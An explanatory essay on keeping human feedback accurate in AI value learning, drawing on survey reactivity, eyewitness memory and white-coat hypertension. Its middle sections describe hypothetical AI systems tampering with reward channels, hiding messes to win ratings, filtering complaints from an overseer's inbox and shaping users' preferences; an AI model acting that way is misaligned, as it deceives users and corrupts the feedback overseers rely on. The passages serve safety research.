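# Protecting the Human as a Source of Information During Value Learning

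## Treating a person as a measuring instrument

In value learning, an artificial system infers what a person wants from their behaviour, ratings or statements instead of working from a fixed goal. A household robot might learn from watching someone tidy a room, and a chatbot from people who compare pairs of its answers and mark the better one. Inferring goals is useful because people find it very hard to write down everything they care about, and a system that pursues an incomplete list can damage what the list leaves out. The *value learning* entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, credits the idea to Daniel Dewey, who proposed in 2011 to give an agent a pool of possible goals, each with a probability that depends on what the agent has observed so far.

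The best-known example today is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find human judgement at every stage of alignment training, from curating data to auditing the finished system, and list biased judgement and limited attention among the bottlenecks.

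A system that learns from a person usually also acts on that person. It chooses the questions, writes the text the person reads and decides how much work to hand over. Any of this can distort the readings, which are the choices, ratings, corrections and answers that the learner treats as evidence of what the person wants. Informational integrity is the degree to which those readings still carry accurate information about the person's preferences despite the learner's actions. No established school of research uses this name, and work relevant to the problem is spread across separate areas. For example, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) places corrupted rewards and side effects under the specification of values, but safe exploration under safe learning. Medical and survey researchers also have long experience of disturbing the people they measure.

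### States, rewards and policies

The standard model of an agent acting step by step is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, rewards, and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. At each step, the reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

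That counting rule is a reward function. It gives each outcome a number, so it can represent a goal or a person's preferences. A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each state, and training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a chatbot in the same terms, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action. Nobody can write out the reward function for a good response, so annotators compare responses and a second model learns to predict their choices. Training then pushes the chatbot towards responses that this reward model scores highly.

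The designer of the rocks-and-diamonds grid knows the right reward function, but in value learning it is hidden, and the learner has to estimate it from a person. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task people have in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives. An agent that maximises the observed reward serves people only so far as the two rewards agree.

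### From a reading to a preference

Taking a temperature requires the height of the mercury and some knowledge of how mercury responds to heat. Inferring a preference works the same way. The learner has a reading, and it needs an observation model, an assumption about how likely each reading is:

P(reading | preference, condition of the person, situation)

The person's condition covers tiredness, mood, skill and knowledge. The situation covers the question, the options on offer and how they appear on the screen. Given such a model, the learner can use Bayes' rule to raise the probability of preferences that made the observed reading likely and lower the rest.

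Almost any behaviour can serve as a reading of what a person wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat comparisons, demonstrations, physical corrections and even pressing an off switch as choices from a set of options, some of which the person never sees listed. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that the person preferred stopping there to letting it finish what it was about to do.

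The usual formula for such choices is the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better options more often but not always. For two options A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B),

$$P(\text{choose } A) = \frac{e^{\beta r(A)}}{e^{\beta r(A)} + e^{\beta r(B)}}$$

The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the chance of a mistake approaches zero. Fixing β at 1 gives the Bradley-Terry-Luce model commonly used in RLHF. Only the difference between the two rewards affects the choice, as Liu and colleagues point out, so comparisons cannot show how good either option is in absolute terms. Because β multiplies that difference, choices between A and B alone cannot distinguish a careless person with a strong preference from a careful person with a weak one.

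Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann formula as the distribution that adds the fewest further assumptions about someone whose choices are, on average, within some margin of the best. Its weakness is that real mistakes have patterns. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), which proposes a replacement, argues that if a model cannot explain what people do when their reward is known, nobody can use it to recover the right reward from behaviour alone. The formula also contains no learning, which is a problem when people are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) therefore has to add a separate assumption that the person's own estimate of the reward improves over time.

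### Three answers from a tired person

Suppose a learner wants to know whether someone prefers A or B and starts at even odds. When rested, the person picks the preferred option 90% of the time, but after a long session of questions this falls to 60%. One answer provides 1 − H(p) of the one bit needed to identify the preference with certainty, where p is the chance of picking the preferred option and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty that remains, in bits.

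| | Rested | Tired |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking the preferred option | 90% | 60% |
| Information in one answer | 0.53 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Odds warranted by one answer | 9 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Odds warranted by three equal answers | 729 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |
| Chance that the conclusion is wrong | 0.14% | 23% |

If the tired person chooses A three times while the learner still assumes 90%, the learner calculates odds of 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, in favour of A. The answers warrant only 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1. The system then plans as though the conclusion were almost certain, although it has nearly one chance in four of being wrong, and the learner has no obvious reason to ask again.

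The same tiredness can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose the learner collects thousands of answers from the tired person, keeps β at its rested value, and estimates how strongly the person prefers A. A 60-40 split implies a reward gap less than a fifth as large as a 90-10 split. The learner would mistake the person's exhaustion for near-indifference, and might then give up A for a small gain elsewhere.

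Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, examined the first kind of error in simulated navigation tasks and in a study with real people. Overestimating β did far more harm than underestimating it. They proved that this happens because the probability the model gives to a person's mistake under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. After a mistake, a learner that sets β too high therefore comes close to ruling out the true reward, while one that sets it too low mostly just learns slowly. To calibrate β, they gave people four known goals to pursue, with five queries for each, and estimated it from how well people did. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) surveys other methods, which let β vary with the type of feedback, the annotator's expertise or the difficulty of the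 question. These help only if the estimate tracks changes in the person, since a β measured at nine in the morning is wrong for the tired answers described above.

### Noise, bias and drift

The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of metrology, defines random error as the part of measurement error that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement. Averaging reduces this noise. The JCGM defines systematic error, or bias, as the part that stays constant or varies predictably, and a known bias can be subtracted.

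An unknown bias is much worse, because more data makes the learner more certain of the wrong thing. Take someone who prefers A but picks B 55% of the time because of how the screen presents the options. After 100 answers, the expected count is 55 for B and 45 for A. From that surplus of ten, a learner that assumes 90% reliability calculates odds of 9 to the tenth power, about 3.5 billion to one, in favour of B.

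A person's condition can add either noise or bias to the data, depending on how its effects are distributed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, include the rater's condition as an explicit variable in the choice formula. Effects that are independent and centred on a stable preference average out as labels accumulate. But if stressful working conditions push most raters the same way for months, averaging does not remove the shift, and it ends up in the reward model. This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and nobody has yet measured the effect in a deployed model.

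Drift is gradual change in the instrument itself. JCGM's *instrumental drift* entry explicitly excludes changes in the quantity being measured. That distinction is easy to apply to a thermometer, which can be put in melting ice to see whether it still shows zero. It is harder to apply to a person, because the instrument and the quantity are both in the person's mind. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits against annotator drift. These work where a right answer exists, so they can show that someone has become careless, but when someone's answers change on a matter of taste or conscience, they cannot show whether the person's judgment has become less reliable or the person has reconsidered.

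In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and included the same six cases in every session. People changed their answer to an identical case about 6 to 20% of the time, more often when the case was hard. Some participants came to use fewer considerations as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. An aligned system ought to follow a considered change of mind and ignore changes caused by fatigue, but the choices alone were not enough to tell the two apart.

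A person may also have no preference to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answer questions without holding an opinion, or make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Treating a person as a measuring instrument assumes that the preference exists before the question is asked. For some questions it doesn't, and a better observation model will not solve that problem.

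### Where the learner's own actions enter

The problems described so far could affect a learner that only watched, but a learner that acts can change every term in the observation model. Its past actions affect the person's condition, the situation in which the person answers and, given enough time, the preference itself. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, note that the standard MDP rules this out by assuming that feedback always reaches the agent intact. Their alternative includes the user, mental state and all, in the state of the world that the agent's actions change. Feedback then passes through a corruption function that depends on that state. Some mathematical results on how much a learner can still recover from corrupted feedback are discouraging. The learner can also benefit from the damage. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, observed that an agent's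 present values can give it a reason to manipulate how it acquires new ones, which makes the learning process riggable. A system without this incentive can still ruin its readings by asking too many questions.

The damage can happen in four ways, one of which is through false beliefs. A cleaning robot that pushes the mess into a cupboard gets a good rating because its owner wrongly believes the kitchen is clean, even though the owner's preferences and judgement are sound. Everitt and colleagues study the general form of this problem, in which an agent influences the information that its reward function receives about the world.

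Altered preferences are harder to detect. Kumar and colleagues imagine a personal assistant that gets its user hooked on addictive games. The user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, so the user rates the assistant more highly. Those ratings may accurately reflect the new preferences, and a test of honesty or consistency would find nothing wrong.

A system can also wear down a person's attention or skill, as in the worked example, and fatigue is only one way this can happen. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that people prefer fluent, agreeable and confident outputs even when these make them less sceptical and encourage them to rely too much on the system. Training on such preferences rewards outputs that make people's later judgements less careful. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) adds that outputs are growing longer and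 more complex, and that errors people make under time pressure get trained into the system.

Finally, the system can interfere with the channel that carries the reading without affecting the person. In the REALab simulator, a reward is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. Moving one block falsifies the current value until the next one is written, while moving the other, which marks the zero point, also falsifies every later value. An office assistant that filters complaints out of its manager's inbox would be interfering with the channel in a similar way.

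The routes differ in how their effects can be undone. A deceived person needs the facts, a tired one needs rest, and a broken channel needs a second channel to check it against. If a person's preference has been altered, there may be nobody who wants to restore the original.

### Compared with what?

People change their minds even without machines, so judging whether a system has damaged a person requires a baseline. One possible baseline is the person as they were when the system arrived. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows a problem with this kind of baseline. In its simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. An agent penalised for irreversible departures from the starting state takes the sushi off the belt, because the starting state can't be restored once the customer eats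 the sushi. A learner held to a person's initial preferences would have a similar reason to prevent those preferences from changing, even as a normal part of growing up.

The inaction baseline avoids this by comparing outcomes with what would have happened had the system done nothing. For preferences, the baseline is what the person would have come to want without the system. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) built a version for systems that choose what people see online. They estimate how a user's tastes would move under a recommender that picks items at random, call the result the natural preference shift, and flag recommenders that push users far from it.

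Nobody observes the inaction baseline for a person who did use the system, so it has to be estimated with a model of how people change. That model is fitted to the same kind of readings whose reliability is in doubt. Distance from the baseline also measures influence rather than harm. A tutor who gives a student a lasting taste for mathematics moves the student away from the baseline, just as a manipulative recommender does to its users. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some safe policies.

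## How asking people changes their answers

Measurement reactivity is a change in people caused by observing, questioning or testing them. Social scientists who study it have an advantage over anyone trying to work out how a recommender affected its users, because they can leave a randomly chosen group alone. That group provides the inaction baseline, at least for group averages, without any model of how preferences change.

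### Being watched at work

The Hawthorne effect is the most famous example, but one of the weakest. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers varied the lighting in three departments of the Hawthorne Works, a telephone-equipment factory near Chicago. According to the textbook story, output rose after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights, because the workers were responding to the attention. Nobody had formally analysed the data, and experts believed the data no longer existed until Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston.

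The engineers always changed the lights for a Monday. Output jumped on those Mondays, but it jumped just as much on Mondays when nobody had touched the lights, because Saturday output was always very low. In the second round of experiments, the engineers varied the light in only one room, where output peaked about 20% above its starting level. Output also rose substantially in a room where the experiments had stopped. Levitt and List found output 3 to 4% higher while experiments were running, after allowing for trends and the amount of light, but this difference disappeared when they compared only days in the same room and month. They also found weak evidence that being studied affected the workers, who responded slightly more to artificial light, which they knew the engineers controlled, than to daylight.

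If being watched adds a fixed amount to workers' output, researchers can estimate that amount by comparing watched workers with similar workers whose output they take from ordinary company records, and then subtract it. The Hawthorne engineers experimented on all three rooms in the first year, so they had no such comparison group, and later analysis cannot create one.

### Surveys that change behaviour

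Better evidence comes from trials that randomly choose who gets a questionnaire. Zwane, Zinman and colleagues (2011), in *Being surveyed can change later behavior and related parameter estimates*, ran five such trials and measured people's later behavior without relying on self-reports. Being surveyed increased the use of water treatment products in Kenya and the purchase of health insurance in the Philippines. It had no detectable effect on borrowing in Morocco or India.

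In one of the Philippine studies, surveyed households were 25% more likely to take out insurance, even when the offer came months later, according to the World Bank's *Sometimes a survey interview bequeaths more than the token gift of appreciation*. Households had little reason to try to please the researchers, since interviewers never came back and at most six of several hundred questions concerned insurance. Zwane and colleagues suspect that the survey reminded people of something they had neglected, whereas they may already have been thinking about loans.

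Asking people the same questions repeatedly can change both their behaviour and what they report. *Providing Safe Water* (Ahuja, Kremer and Zwane, 2010) describes a trial in which Kenyan mothers were asked about their children's diarrhoea either every two weeks or every six months. Those asked every two weeks reported less diarrhoea. Chlorine tests showed that they also treated their water more often, so some of the improvement may have been real, but they may also have grown tired of the questions or wanted to give a good impression. The combined effect was large enough to change the conclusion about whether protecting springs from contamination worked.

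A survey can also move people in a direction its designers would not expect. In January 2008, researchers offered a questionnaire about financial needs in retirement to 2,755 of the 5,435 eligible members of a Dutch internet panel, chosen at random. None of the questions was about saving. *Can Survey Participation Alter Household Saving Behaviour?* (Crossley, de Bresser and colleagues, 2017) used tax records and found that households that answered the questionnaire had cut their saving rate by 3.5 percentage points, from a base of only 1.5%. The effect came mainly from older and more educated households, which had generous pensions and often expected their housing costs to fall. The questionnaire may have moved them away from the baseline by helping them realise that they were saving more than they needed to.

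Most research in this area concerns the question-behaviour effect, in which asking people about a behaviour changes how much of it they do. Wood, Conner and Miles (2016), in *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour*, pooled 116 published tests and found an average increase of 0.24 standard deviations. That is probably too high. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, pooled 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 people and found an effect of 0.06, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to roughly the 52nd. They also found signs that positive results were more likely to be published. The effect averaged −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.04) in the six preregistered trials and 0.09 in the other 37.

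There is still some reason to believe that questions change behaviour. The 22 trials at low risk of bias gave an effect of 0.07, and results differed between trials by more than chance would explain. Two small trials of flossing found an effect of 0.50, compared with 0.04 for medical screening. A single question probably changes most people's behaviour very little, but has larger effects in particular settings that nobody can yet predict well.

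Researchers can correct a group average for survey effects if they left some people out of the survey at random, but they can't correct the data for one household because nobody knows what that household would have done without the survey. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommend preventing these effects by using clinic or school records where possible and keeping contact with participants to a minimum.

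### Separating the test from the treatment

Leaving out the survey is harder when researchers want to measure people before and after a treatment, since the first measurement may alter the second. *Research participation effects*, a review of how taking part in research changes people, credits the psychologist Richard Solomon with describing this problem. His solution, published in 1949, was a design with four groups.

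Suppose researchers want to know whether a film makes people more willing to donate their organs, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. They worry that a questionnaire before the film will start people thinking about organ donation, so they randomly assign people to four groups. The scores in this example are invented.

| Group | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire and film | 40 | 64 |
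| Questionnaire only | 40 | 47 |
| Film only | not measured | 52 |
| Neither | not measured | 42 |

1. Because chance decided who went where, the people who got neither must also have started at about 40. They finished at 42, so the passage of time added 2 points.
2. People who got only the questionnaire finished at 47. Compared with 42, the questionnaire added 5 points.
3. People who saw only the film finished at 52, so the film added 10 points.
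4. Among people who had answered the questionnaire, the film raised the final score from 47 to 64, or 17 points. The extra 7 points are an interaction: the questionnaire made people more receptive to the film.

Judging only by the first group's before and after scores, the film appears to have an effect of 24 points. Adding a control group that also fills in the questionnaire lowers the estimate to 17, which is still far too high for members of the public who will see the film without a questionnaire. Only the groups that skipped the first questionnaire can be used to find the true effect for those viewers, which is 10 points.

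The design needs four times as many people as a simple two-group trial to measure the interaction as precisely as that trial measures a treatment effect. This is because the interaction combines four averages, each from a quarter of the sample. The design also measures only average effects. A system that learns from one person can't both question that person and leave them unquestioned, but a company with many users could withhold a question from a random subset to measure the question's average effect.

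### Answers the researcher seems to want

People sometimes change their answers without changing their minds. In 1962 the psychiatrist Martin Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that tell participants what an experimenter hopes to find. Orne argued that participants generally want to be useful, so they look for these cues and act on them. Acquaintances he asked to do five push-ups as a favour tended to ask why, while people who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked where. In another test, Orne handed participants 2,000 sheets of additions, took away their watches and told them to keep working until he returned. He gave up after five and a half hours, before the participants did.

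To check for such cues, Orne proposed describing the procedure to people who have not taken part and asking how they would behave. If their predictions match the results, the cues alone could have produced those results. This check can show that a result is suspect but not how much the cues affected it, so researchers mostly try to prevent the problem by hiding the hypothesis, as medicine does with blinding.

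Of the effects in this section, this one leaves the best chance of recovering the participant's real opinion, because they still hold it and may reveal it when asked by someone with no stake in the answer. That chance is lost if people come to believe what they said out of politeness. A learner that asks people whether its new version is an improvement would be cueing them to say yes. It could instead ask them to compare the versions without labels.

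### The effect of an earlier question

Even a neutral question can affect the answer to the next one. Wang and Busemeyer (2013) discuss an example from a review of American opinion polls, in which pollsters asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. When the question about Gore came first, 76% of people said he was, compared with 66% when it came after the question about Clinton.

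Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, tested whether the mathematics of quantum theory, in which measuring one property disturbs another, could explain why question order changes people's answers. They did not suggest that the brain is a quantum device. Their model represents an opinion as a vector ψ of length one. Saying yes to question A applies a projection A, which keeps only the part of the vector that agrees with that answer, and saying no applies I − A, where I leaves the vector unchanged. Question B works the same way. Answering the first question changes the vector, so the second question acts on a different vector than it would have if asked first.

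The chance of two answers is the squared length of what remains after both projections. When A comes first, the chance of giving the same answer to both questions, yes-yes or no-no, is therefore

$$\langle\psi,\,[ABA+(I-A)(I-B)(I-A)]\,\psi\rangle=\langle\psi,\,[I-A-B+AB+BA]\,\psi\rangle$$

Swapping A and B leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the model predicts that question order can change the answers to each question but not the share of people whose two answers match. This prediction has no parameters to fit, so the data could easily have contradicted it. It held up well in 70 national surveys and two laboratory experiments. In the Clinton and Gore poll, about 78% of people gave matching answers whichever question came first.

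A simple model can produce this impressive regularity without quantum mathematics. Suppose a fixed fraction c of people repeat whatever they said first, while everyone else is unaffected by order and gives matching answers with probability m. The share of matching answers is then c + (1 − c)m, whichever question comes first. The surveys show that order effects have a structure, but they don't establish what mental process produces it.

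Pollsters can easily correct for question order across a whole population. They ask half the sample the two questions in one order and half in the other, then use only each person's first answer, which the other question hasn't influenced. Randomising the order for every respondent also stops the bias from pushing everyone the same way. Neither method removes the bias from an individual's second answer, so when a learner asks one user hundreds of questions, only the first answer is free of influence from earlier ones.

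### Eyewitnesses

Eyewitness memory is the clearest case of a first question changing the person being asked, partly because experimenters know what the witness really saw. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. Students who heard that the cars "smashed" estimated 40.5 miles per hour on average, against 31.8 for those who heard "contacted". In a second experiment, Loftus and Palmer brought students back after a week and asked whether they had seen broken glass. There was none in the film, but 32% of those who had heard "smashed" said yes, compared with 14% of those who had heard "hit" and 12% of those who had not been asked about speed.

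In 1978, Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed people slides of a car at a road sign, then asked a question that mentioned a sign in passing. Later, 75% of people picked the slide they had seen if the question had mentioned the correct sign, but only 41% did if it had mentioned the wrong one.

Psychologists disagreed about whether such questions erase the original memory. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued in 1985 that they need not. In their experiments, a witness might see a hammer and then read about a screwdriver. The final test left out the screwdriver and offered a hammer or a wrench. Misled witnesses chose the hammer about as often as witnesses who had not been misled. Some information can therefore survive a false suggestion, but to reach it the questioner has to know what the suggestion was and find a question that avoids it.

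A police lineup can't avoid contaminating a witness's memory, because police have to show the suspect's face to ask about it. The witness compares each face with a memory of the culprit, and in doing so forms a new memory of each face, even if they reject them all. When the suspect appears again, the face seems familiar, and the witness may mistake familiarity from the lineup for familiarity from the crime. John Wixted, Gary Wells, Loftus and Brandon Garrett therefore argued in 2021 that police and courts should test a witness's memory of a suspect only once. Wixted explained in the Association for Psychological Science's *One and Done* that once a memory is contaminated, "there is no way to decontaminate it."

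Their main example is the case of Charles Flores, whom a Texas court sentenced to death for a 1998 murder near Dallas. A neighbour, Jill Barganier, had seen two men enter the victim's house and described both as white with long hair. Flores is Hispanic and had short hair. Barganier picked no one from a photo lineup of Flores and five similar-looking men, but confidently identified Flores at the trial, 13 months after the crime. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the US Supreme Court rejected Flores's latest petition in June 2026.

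Wixted and colleagues regard the rejected lineup as evidence of innocence, since it was the only uncontaminated test. The case can't show how much damage the lineup did by itself, because a police officer had also hypnotised Barganier, and by the trial Flores was sitting in court as the defendant. But the sketch Barganier helped make after the hypnosis still showed a white man with shoulder-length hair, so the change probably came later.

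The Association for Psychological Science's *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* describes an earlier study by Garrett of 161 wrongful convictions that involved mistaken witnesses. In almost 57% of them, a witness who was certain at trial recalled having first picked someone else or nobody (64 cases) or having first had low confidence (34 cases). Because the study covered only wrongful convictions, its figures can't be used to estimate how often late identifications are mistaken in general.

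Experiments can show how repeating a lineup changes witnesses' answers, at least for simple crimes. Lin, Strube and Roediger (2019), in *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification*, showed people a 23-second video of a laptop theft and then the same six-person lineup twice, days apart. Because all six faces reappeared, the repetition didn't reveal whom the police suspected, as it would if only the suspect appeared in both lineups. The share of participants who picked someone rose from 59% in the first lineup to 71% in the second in one experiment (591 participants) and from 67% to 79% in the other (883 participants), but they became no better at picking the thief. Of those who wrongly picked someone from a lineup without the thief, about two thirds made a consistent choice the second time.

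One result favours the courts, since it suggests that second identifications keep some value under good conditions. People who repeated their choice did not become more confident. Identifications made with at least 90% confidence were right 83 to 93% of the time in the second lineup, which was not reliably worse than in the first. However, the participants had no contact with police or news reports, and they waited days instead of a year. The accuracy figure also counts only a sixth of the wrong picks from lineups without the thief. This assumes that people are no more likely to pick an innocent suspect than any of the other five faces, which is false when only the suspect's face is familiar.

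Early questions can also help preserve a memory. In a Binghamton University experiment described by Lab Manager, students who answered questions about a filmed purse-snatching right after watching it remembered it more accurately two days later than students who were first questioned then. The best time for a careful first test is therefore early. After that, investigators can protect the witness's first answers only by recording them, along with the witness's confidence, and giving them more weight than anything the witness says later. A value learner could treat a person's first answers the same way, instead of letting newer answers overwrite them.

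### When there was nothing to measure

A witness's memory at least began with a real culprit. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave psychologists reason to doubt that preferences always have a comparable original. In 1971 they offered people pairs of bets like these:

- a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1
- a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 participants in the first experiment, 127 did this every time they chose the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little, whereas people choosing between bets pay more attention to the odds. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that these reversals would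 disappear with real money and better controls, but the reversals persisted.

No single reward function can rank the safer bet both above and below the riskier one. A learner using the Boltzmann model from the previous section would have to treat the conflict as random error, although most of the errors run in the same direction. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) go further and argue that asking is itself an intervention, since people often form a preference only while answering. Making a choice can also change what people want afterwards, and Kanwal and Tran report that this happens most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain.

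Someone who has hated coriander for thirty years will probably say so in any format, so this does not show that people make up all their preferences on the spot. The problem is worst for unfamiliar choices, which are also the ones a learner most needs to ask about. Averaging the choice with the price doesn't correct it, because the result is a ranking the person never expressed. But a learner can ask the same question in several ways. If the answers keep changing with the format, the person hasn't decided yet, and the learner should avoid acting as though they had.

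## Measurement that disturbs the patient

Unlike a preference, which may not exist until someone asks about it, blood pressure is there all day. Researchers can therefore compare a reading taken by a doctor with one taken when no doctor is there, to see how much the doctor's presence changes the reading.

### White-coat hypertension

In 1983 the Italian physician Giuseppe Mancia and colleagues studied patients whose blood pressure was recorded continuously through a thin tube in an artery. According to *The Influence of Factors such as Anxiety on the White Coat Effect*, when a doctor in a white coat entered the room, pressure rose by an average of 27/14 mmHg (the first number is the pressure when the heart beats, the second the pressure between beats). The rise peaked within four minutes and then gradually faded. A rise of that size would take someone from a healthy 120/80 to 147/94, past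 the usual clinic threshold for hypertension of 140/90.

A cuff used at that moment would give a correct reading, because the pressure really had risen. The mistake is to assume it stays that high for the rest of the day.

Patients don't quickly get used to the doctor from one visit to the next. In *Doctor-elicited blood pressure rises*, Mancia, Parati and colleagues (1985) recorded 16 patients over four closely spaced visits. Blood pressure, averaged over the whole heartbeat, rose by 22.6 mmHg at the first visit and 21.4 at the fourth. Waiting reduced the rise more than returning did, with only 3 to 5 mmHg left by the tenth minute of a visit.

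Doctors can't just subtract 20 from every reading either. The standard errors in the 1985 study imply that the rise varied between patients with a standard deviation of roughly 7 to 12 mmHg. The rise also depends on who takes the reading. The University of Aberdeen's *'White coat' impact on blood pressure greater than thought* describes a study of 8,575 patients in which readings for people with very high blood pressure rose by as much as 29 units with a doctor and 17 with a nurse. Asking patients whether they feel nervous may not reveal who is affected, since *The Influence of Factors such as Anxiety on the White Coat Effect* found no significant difference in anxiety between treated patients who showed the effect and those who didn't.

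The better solution is to take readings without a doctor present. The American Heart Association's *How a doctor's presence may alter blood pressure readings* (2021) describes a study that recorded patients' nerve activity as well as their blood pressure. Patients showed a typical fight-or-flight response when a doctor was present and none when they were alone, and their peak pressure was about 14 points lower without the doctor. Ambulatory monitoring avoids the doctor's presence by using a cuff that patients wear at home and at work, which inflates by itself at intervals over 24 hours.

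Once doctors had these monitors, they could recognise white-coat hypertension as a separate diagnosis. *Dependable approaches to hypertension management* defines it as repeated clinic readings of at least 140/90 with readings below 135/85 elsewhere, and reports that 10 to 40% of people diagnosed with hypertension in the clinic have it. Without a second measurement, many people with white-coat hypertension could take drugs for years for a condition that appears mainly in front of doctors. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has advised doctors since 2011 to confirm a raised clinic reading with ambulatory monitoring, or with home readings if the patient can't tolerate the monitor. The US Preventive Services Task Force also recommends confirmation outside the clinic before treatment starts.

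### Blinding

Many medical trials depend on the judgment of people who have opinions about whether a drug works, rather than on a device such as a blood pressure monitor. A neurologist may have to judge how disabled a patient is, and a patient may have to rate their own pain. Blinding means hiding from these people which treatment the patient received.

*Blinding in Clinical Trials* explains that patients who know their treatment may have different expectations, follow the instructions less carefully or look for other care outside the trial. These reactions can change the patient's health as well as the report of it, and blinding the patient guards against both changes. Blinding the assessor mainly protects the rating, because an assessor who hopes a new treatment works may rate borderline cases in its favor.

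A Canadian trial in multiple sclerosis shows the size of the risk. Blinded and unblinded neurologists examined the same patients, and John Noseworthy and colleagues compared their scores in 1994. The unblinded neurologists found that one of the treatments helped, but the blinded neurologists found no benefit.

*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* collects estimates of how much unblinded assessors overstate effects when the outcome is a matter of judgement. For yes-or-no outcomes, unblinded assessors produced odds ratios that were 0.64 times those of blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). Where blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded ones would typically find about 0.51. An odds ratio below 1 means bad outcomes were less common with the treatment, so the lower figure makes the treatment look more effective. On measurement scales,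 unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations.

The exaggeration disappeared in an analysis that combined subjective and objective outcomes (ratio 1.01), probably because some outcomes leave little room for judgement. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* gives death from any cause as an example of an outcome that unblinded assessment is unlikely to bias. Ratings of a chatbot's answers are much more like the neurologists' scores, because they depend on judgement.

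Trials that skip blinding may be worse in other ways, so comparing them with blinded trials gives weaker evidence than comparing blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trial. *The impact of blinding on trial results* therefore rates the within-trial evidence as moderately certain for yes-or-no outcomes, and the evidence from comparisons between trials as low certainty.

Patients who know which treatment they are getting may distort results even more than assessors do. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* reports that such patients exaggerated the benefits by 0.56 standard deviations, and by more in trials of invasive procedures. It adds that no statistical method can reliably remove this bias afterwards. The problem is serious for surgery and psychotherapy, where patients usually can't be kept from knowing their treatment.

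### When the patient's scale changes

Even a perfectly blinded patient can give misleading ratings if illness or treatment changes what the numbers mean to them. Suppose someone about to have an operation rates their pain as 5 on a scale where 10 is the worst pain they can imagine. They then learn from the operation that pain can get much worse than they had imagined. If they rate their pain as 5 again a month later, they may be in more pain than before.

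In 1999 the health psychologists Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz proposed an influential model of this problem, which they called response shift. It has three forms:

- Recalibration changes the person's internal standard, as in the pain example.
- Reprioritisation changes how much different parts of life matter to them, for instance when family comes to matter more than work.
- Reconceptualisation changes what they take a term such as "quality of life" to mean.

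Patients who recalibrate are judging themselves by a different standard. Patients who reprioritise may have reconsidered what makes their life good, so correcting for that change as if it were an error would discard their present values. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, a 2021 revision of the theory, defines response shift as the part of an observed change that a change in the thing being measured can't fully explain, and treats recalibration as one possible cause.

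A randomised control group solved many of the problems with surveys, but it doesn't necessarily solve this one. *The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer* traces the idea to education research in the 1970s, when G. S. Howard and colleagues noted that comparing before-and-after ratings assumes people use the same standard over time and between groups. If only the treated patients change their standard, the difference between the groups combines the treatment's effect on health with its effect on that standard.

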